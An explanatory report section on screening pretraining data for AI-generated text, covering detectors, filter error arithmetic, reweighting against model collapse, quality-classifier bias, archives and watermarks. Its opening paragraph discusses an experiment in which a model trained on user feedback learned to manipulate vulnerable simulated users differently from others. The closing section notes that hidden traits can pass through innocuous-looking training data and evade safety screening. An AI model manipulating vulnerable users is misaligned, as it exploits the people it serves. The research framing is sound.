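Williams and colleagues designed the experiment to produce these failures. They decided what the simulated users would reward, and their descriptions of the vulnerable users implied gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. They call one of their other settings unrealistic. The results therefore don't measure how often real feedback teaches a model to manipulate people. But they show that a model that can tell users apart can learn a different habit for each group, so a developer can't assume that good ratings from the majority will cancel out the bad incentives from a few.

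## Can junk be detected and removed before training?

Apart from users' ratings, which shape a model during training, most junk arrives as text that a developer can screen beforehand. Ordinary filters are designed mainly to catch spam, broken pages and poor writing. Removing AI text as well would stop much reingested output and slow unplanned recursive training, but this is possible only if a program can recognise that text.

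### How detectors recognise AI text

One kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Open Pangram, the free detector used in two of the web surveys, is a small Llama model fine-tuned in this way. Such classifiers do best on text that resembles their examples. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) used a classifier trained on the output of 27 language models. An earlier version of the paper reported that the classifier was 94.8% accurate on familiar kinds of text but 86.1% accurate on new subjects and text by GPT-4, whose output was not in its training data.

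Binoculars, the second detector in one of those surveys, needs no labelled examples. It compares how predictable a text is to two similar language models. With surprise measured as negative log-probability, the score is

average surprise of model A at the text / average surprise of model A at model B's predictions

A low score points to AI text, because language models tend to choose words that other models rate as likely. Dividing by the second term adjusts for the subject, since a page about Estonian beekeeping contains words that model A rates as unlikely whoever wrote it. Suppose model B's predictions for such a page have an average surprise of 3.0 for model A. A person's version with a surprise of 3.3 then scores 1.1, and a chatbot's version with a surprise of 2.4 scores 0.8.

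In benchmark tests by Visokay and colleagues, the two detectors did about equally well on fully AI-written English but not on other text.

| Text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| AI-written text in other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| English co-written by a person and a model | 94.2% | 34.1% |

The model wrote a median of 77% of the tokens in the co-written texts, so the last row is weak evidence about light editing. Pangram's commercial detector caught 70.8% of the non-English texts, so better results are possible. But more than half of the non-English pages in the web sample were in languages that none of the tests covered. Detectors are weakest on short texts, which contain fewer clues.

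### What a filter leaves behind

Take 1,000 pages, of which 240 contain AI text, close to the estimate for the crawled web in August 2026. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity removes 216 of the AI pages and leaves 24. It also discards 15 of the 760 human pages. AI pages then make up 24 of the remaining 769, or 3.1%. If p is the AI share at the start,

AI share afterwards = p(1 − sensitivity) / (p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity)

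The first two rows of the table use invented error rates. The other rows combine Open Pangram's benchmark results with its false flags on old web pages, except for the 98% specificity for other languages, which is an assumption.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | AI pages left | Human pages discarded | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 98% | 24 | 15 | 3.1% |
| Weak | 50% | 98% | 120 | 15 | 13.9% |
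| Open Pangram, English | 72% | 95.5% | 67 | 34 | 8.5% |
| Open Pangram, English mixed with another language | 72% | 71.5% | 67 | 217 | 11.0% |
| Open Pangram, other languages | 36% | 98% | 154 | 15 | 17.1% |

Filtering is less worthwhile when AI text is rare. AI pages made up at most about 6% of Olmo 3's English crawl. At that share, a filter with Open Pangram's error rates for English would remove 43 of the 60 AI pages in every thousand, along with 42 human pages. The false flags clustered on particular websites, so the filter would remove human pages from some sites more than others.

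Running a second detector helps less when it misses some of the same texts as the first, as Open Pangram and Binoculars do. The correlation that Visokay and colleagues report (0.27) implies that at least one of the two would catch about 87% of the English benchmark texts, compared with 92% if their mistakes were unrelated. A filter that discards whatever either detector flags also discards every text that either one flags wrongly.

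Speed is another constraint. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts per second in the study. At that rate, it would take ten years to process the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's crawl after deduplication, so a developer would have to run many copies at once.

### Can a detector prevent collapse?

A developer can use a detector's score to make suspect text rarer in training, without discarding all of it. Drayson and colleagues tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning small models on a mixture of Wikipedia articles and model output, with nothing to indicate which was which. If the detector gave a text a probability q of being AI-written, the researchers drew it for training with a weight proportional to

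(1 − q)^b

A text with q = 0.5 is five times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9 when b = 1, and 25 times as likely when b = 2.

In the earlier version, models trained on the whole of a half-human, half-synthetic mixture got worse over the generations, and weighting the texts prevented this. In the final generation, weighting lowered perplexity by 26% for GPT-2 when the models had sampled from all possible tokens, but by only 1.5–4.5% in the other three combinations of model and sampling method.

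The weighted models outperformed models trained on the human text alone, which is all that a perfect detector would have kept, so some of the synthetic text was apparently useful. However, the weighted training set was three times as large as the human one, counting repeats, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

As the unprotected models deteriorated, their text became easier to detect, so the hardest text to detect is probably competent prose from a good model. That is also what a chatbot user is most likely to publish. The final paper covers four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works for pretraining a large model on a real crawl.

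### Judging a dataset as a whole

Before using a dataset, a developer may only want to know roughly how much AI text it contains. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, estimate this from the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each text. All three should be lower for AI text. The researchers combine them into one score,

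s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f holds the dataset's three values, μ holds the averages for clean text, and Σ describes how much the values normally vary and how they are correlated. With a single feature, s would be the number of standard deviations between the dataset and the clean average.

In tests on collections of 20 documents, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of contaminated text. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. But the contamination consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers wrote by hand, which are much easier to spot than a chatbot's prose.

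At first, a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones, which are naturally repetitive. Setting the threshold with a separate set of 100 documents lowered the false-alarm rate to 4–7% in every field.

Myakala and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated dataset and trained a small model on the rest. This brought no improvement, because the contamination hadn't measurably harmed the model. When they removed 75% of the dataset, the model did worse, because this also removed some of the facts it was supposed to learn. The method remains unproven, and it is slow. Without optimisation, comparing the three models' predictions on a billion tokens took at least 3,674 hours on one processor core. At that rate, a training set the size of Olmo 3's would take more than 21 million hours.

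### Choosing text that surprises the model

In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) select training text without needing to know whether a human or an AI wrote it. They suspect that collapse comes from training on text that a model can already predict well. In each of ten rounds, they ranked a pool of human and AI texts by the current model's perplexity and fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 texts it predicted least well. For Llama 2, one Wikipedia passage had a perplexity of 1.6 and one scientific abstract had 44.5, so the abstract would rank far higher.

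This kept the model's output about as varied as training on randomly chosen human text did, and slightly raised accuracy on a test of common sense. The model also concentrated less of its probability on a few tokens. Nearly all the selected texts were written by humans, so the ranking worked partly as a detector. But it selected few Wikipedia texts, which a developer would normally want.

The pool contained only clean source material and model output. In a raw crawl, the most surprising pages would include random characters and badly extracted tables, so a developer would have to remove those first. Some older filters instead kept the text that a simple model predicted most easily, which may well favour AI prose.

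The ranking also has to be repeated. After the model in the experiment had trained mainly on one collection, it predicted that collection's texts better, and the collection supplied fewer texts in the next round. Each new ranking of a large dataset would require running the model over all of it again.

### Do quality filters favour AI text?

Few developers are known to run AI detectors on their pretraining data, but most use quality classifiers, many of which were trained on AI-generated text or AI judgements. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), Llama 3's developers trained their classifier on scores from a Llama 2 chat model.

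To explain why OLMo 2's training data contained more leaked test questions than OLMo 1's, *Gaperon* measured how highly different classifiers ranked test questions hidden in a large web dataset. It concluded that the choice of classifier can strongly affect such leaks. It also suggests that OLMo 2's classifier, which learned partly from AI-written instructions, may favour short questions with direct answers, the format of many benchmarks.

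*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three classifiers. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two gave slightly larger increases. Depending on the classifier, 5–7% of the pages failed the usual threshold of 3 before the rewrite but passed after it.

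Part of the problem comes from the grades that the classifiers are trained to imitate. When students graded 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

The experiment shows that classifiers give higher scores to a tidy, encyclopedic style, which AI text often has. It included no human rewrites of the same pages, so it can't show whether classifiers also score AI text higher than equally tidy human text.

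*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of standard filters on human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and on AI-written comments. The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from a varied set of comments by several models. They removed more text from more uniform AI comments, so variety seemed to matter more than who wrote the comments. The quality classifier put the less varied AI comments mostly in its middle tier and spread the human ones more widely, so the effect on the share of AI text would depend on where a developer set the threshold. AI can polish articles much more than comments, so these comments are a poor stand-in for articles.

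Two other findings suggest how a quality filter could come to favor AI text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a quality classifier had learned to score text partly by its length. Since AI text is more common on longer pages, favoring longer text could raise the share of AI text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied search models, which rank passages by how well they match a question. One model strongly favored human passages after training on human text, but favored AI passages after training on an AI-written version of the same dataset. Quality classifiers may behave differently, and nobody has published a count of AI pages before and after quality filtering.

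### Does all AI text need to go?

Filtering by origin removes good text along with bad. If someone uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in a report of their own research, a filter that removes pages flagged as AI-written could discard the research too.

*It's All Training* (2026) offers the strongest evidence that AI text can be worth keeping. The researchers trained models only on synthetic text generated from more than 50,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked each model about people and things covered in those articles and checked its claims against Wikipedia. Among the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute, their model with 600 million parameters was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

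The result depends on testing the models on subjects that the synthetic text covered. On other Wikipedia subjects, the largest of these models declined to answer 67% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time and was 81% accurate. The synthetic text was also generated from selected sources, unlike a typical AI-written web page. The experiment is a good argument against treating all AI-written text as junk, but it doesn't justify keeping AI-written adverts.

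### Older archives, licences and labels

Developers can also look for text whose origin is known. Burden and colleagues compare web data from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it is free of fallout. They worry that companies with large collections of older data, such as email and messaging providers, will have an advantage that newcomers can't buy.

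This concern seems overstated for the public web, since Common Crawl offers its older snapshots for free. A page in a 2021 snapshot must have existed in 2021, even if someone has changed its date, which Burden and colleagues warn is easy to do. The concern still applies to private messages and pages that no crawler saved. For these, Burden and colleagues propose requiring holders to share their data for a fee, perhaps through an international body. Existing competition law offers little help, because a newcomer would have to prove that the holder dominates a market and abuses its position.

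The main drawback of relying on old archives is that they miss everything that has happened since. They also contain plenty of junk. The machine translations, gambling spam and "vegetative electron microscopy" described earlier all got onto the web before ChatGPT.

Licensed text can be recent, but developers have to pay for it, and exclusive contracts may shut out competitors. A licence also doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. They also describe a dispute over the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose organisers put the winning story under review in October 2026 after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and no one can settle the question from the detector's result or the text.

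Provenance records are meant to stay attached to a document and list who made it and with what tools. They work only if websites, crawlers and writing software all preserve the information, but ordinary text extraction removes it. They don't cover the existing web, and a writer can paste in a chatbot's answer and publish it under their own name.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company adds to text while its model writes. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as preferred at each position, and the model picks those tokens more often. Human text should contain about 50% preferred tokens. Fewer than one in ten million human texts of 200 tokens would contain at least 140 preferred tokens by chance. Short passages are hard to judge because about 6% of human texts of 20 tokens would contain at least 14, the same proportion.

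Adding a watermark takes few resources, but a strong one can make the writing worse, and AI companies would have to give developers a way to check for it. Watermarking misses text from companies that don't take part, text from downloadable models whose users have switched it off, and much reworded or translated text. The EU's AI Act has rules on marking AI output, but Burden and colleagues consider its requirements for training data insufficient because they apply to AI developers and not to data suppliers.

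### Junk that passes the checks

Even a perfect record of who wrote each page would not identify false claims or spam written by people. People can also deliberately fool quality filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone spreading propaganda could disguise it by rewriting it in an encyclopedic style.

Readers cannot detect some harmful data by inspecting it, such as the number lists that passed on a preference for owls. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

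Developers can catch some of these problems by briefly training a model on the data and testing what changes, as the Olmo team did with candidate datasets. But they notice only the changes they test for, and a short run on a different model may not reveal a trait that passes only between closely matched models.
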